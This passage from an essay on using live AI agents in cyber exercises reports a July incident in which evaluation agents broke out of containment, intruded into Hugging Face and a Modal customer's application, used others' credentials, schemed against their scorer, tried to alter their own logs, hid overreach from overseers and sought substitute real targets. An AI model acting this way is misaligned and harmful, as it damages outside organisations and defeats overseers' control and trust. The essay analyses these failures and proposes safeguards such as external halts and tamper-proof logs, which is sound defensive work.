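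Overall, the agents resemble the self-interested opponent described by Arora, Dinitz and colleagues more than one that sets out to hurt the defenders. They schemed against the scorer and mostly ignored the people. The evidence that they ignored people is weaker, because the model that searched the transcripts tended to favour the agents, and nobody asked it to establish what they would have done in other circumstances. An exercise in which an AI forges messages to turn two governments against each other therefore goes well beyond what happened in July. Organisers may have good reason to run one, since later systems could be more capable, but the Hugging Face intrusion isn't evidence that current agents behave that way.

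### The hazard of using live models

ExploitGym was close to free play. OpenAI gave the models a goal, let them choose their moves and relied on the network to contain the consequences. Locked Shields also relies on an isolated network, but its attackers are people who know the exercise's boundaries and don't want to cross them.

The failure harmed outsiders. Besides Hugging Face, the agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used somebody's account at a storage service. In one earlier case, on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run reached the web through a service that OpenAI provided for limited access. They found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI set the amount of web access separately for different runs, so a slightly too permissive setting can expose real organisations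 before any agent has broken out of its environment.

The problem extends beyond one series of tests. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate from this one. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

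Containment gets harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1 per cent with ten agents but 86 per cent with 20,000 (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰), and the first to get out can tell the rest. Organisers who use live models because people cannot imitate a swarm therefore also take on a greater risk of escape.

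A human red-cell member who meets an armed police officer stops playing and shows a letter. The July agents had no equivalent procedure, and those that noticed they had gone too far told nobody outside the group. Control staff would need a way to stop every copy from outside, and would have to test it before the exercise. OpenAI is now building tools to halt whole classes of evaluation, and two independent layers of network isolation for risky work. Evaluators would also need a log that the models could not reach, because many of the July agents tried to alter theirs.

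Checking that the objective is achievable is just as important. A human red cell that finds its target impossible will complain to the organisers, but some of these agents looked for another target. If the water utility asks a model to change the chlorine dose on a copy of its network, someone should first confirm that this can be done on the copy. Otherwise, the model might be able to complete the task only at the real plant.
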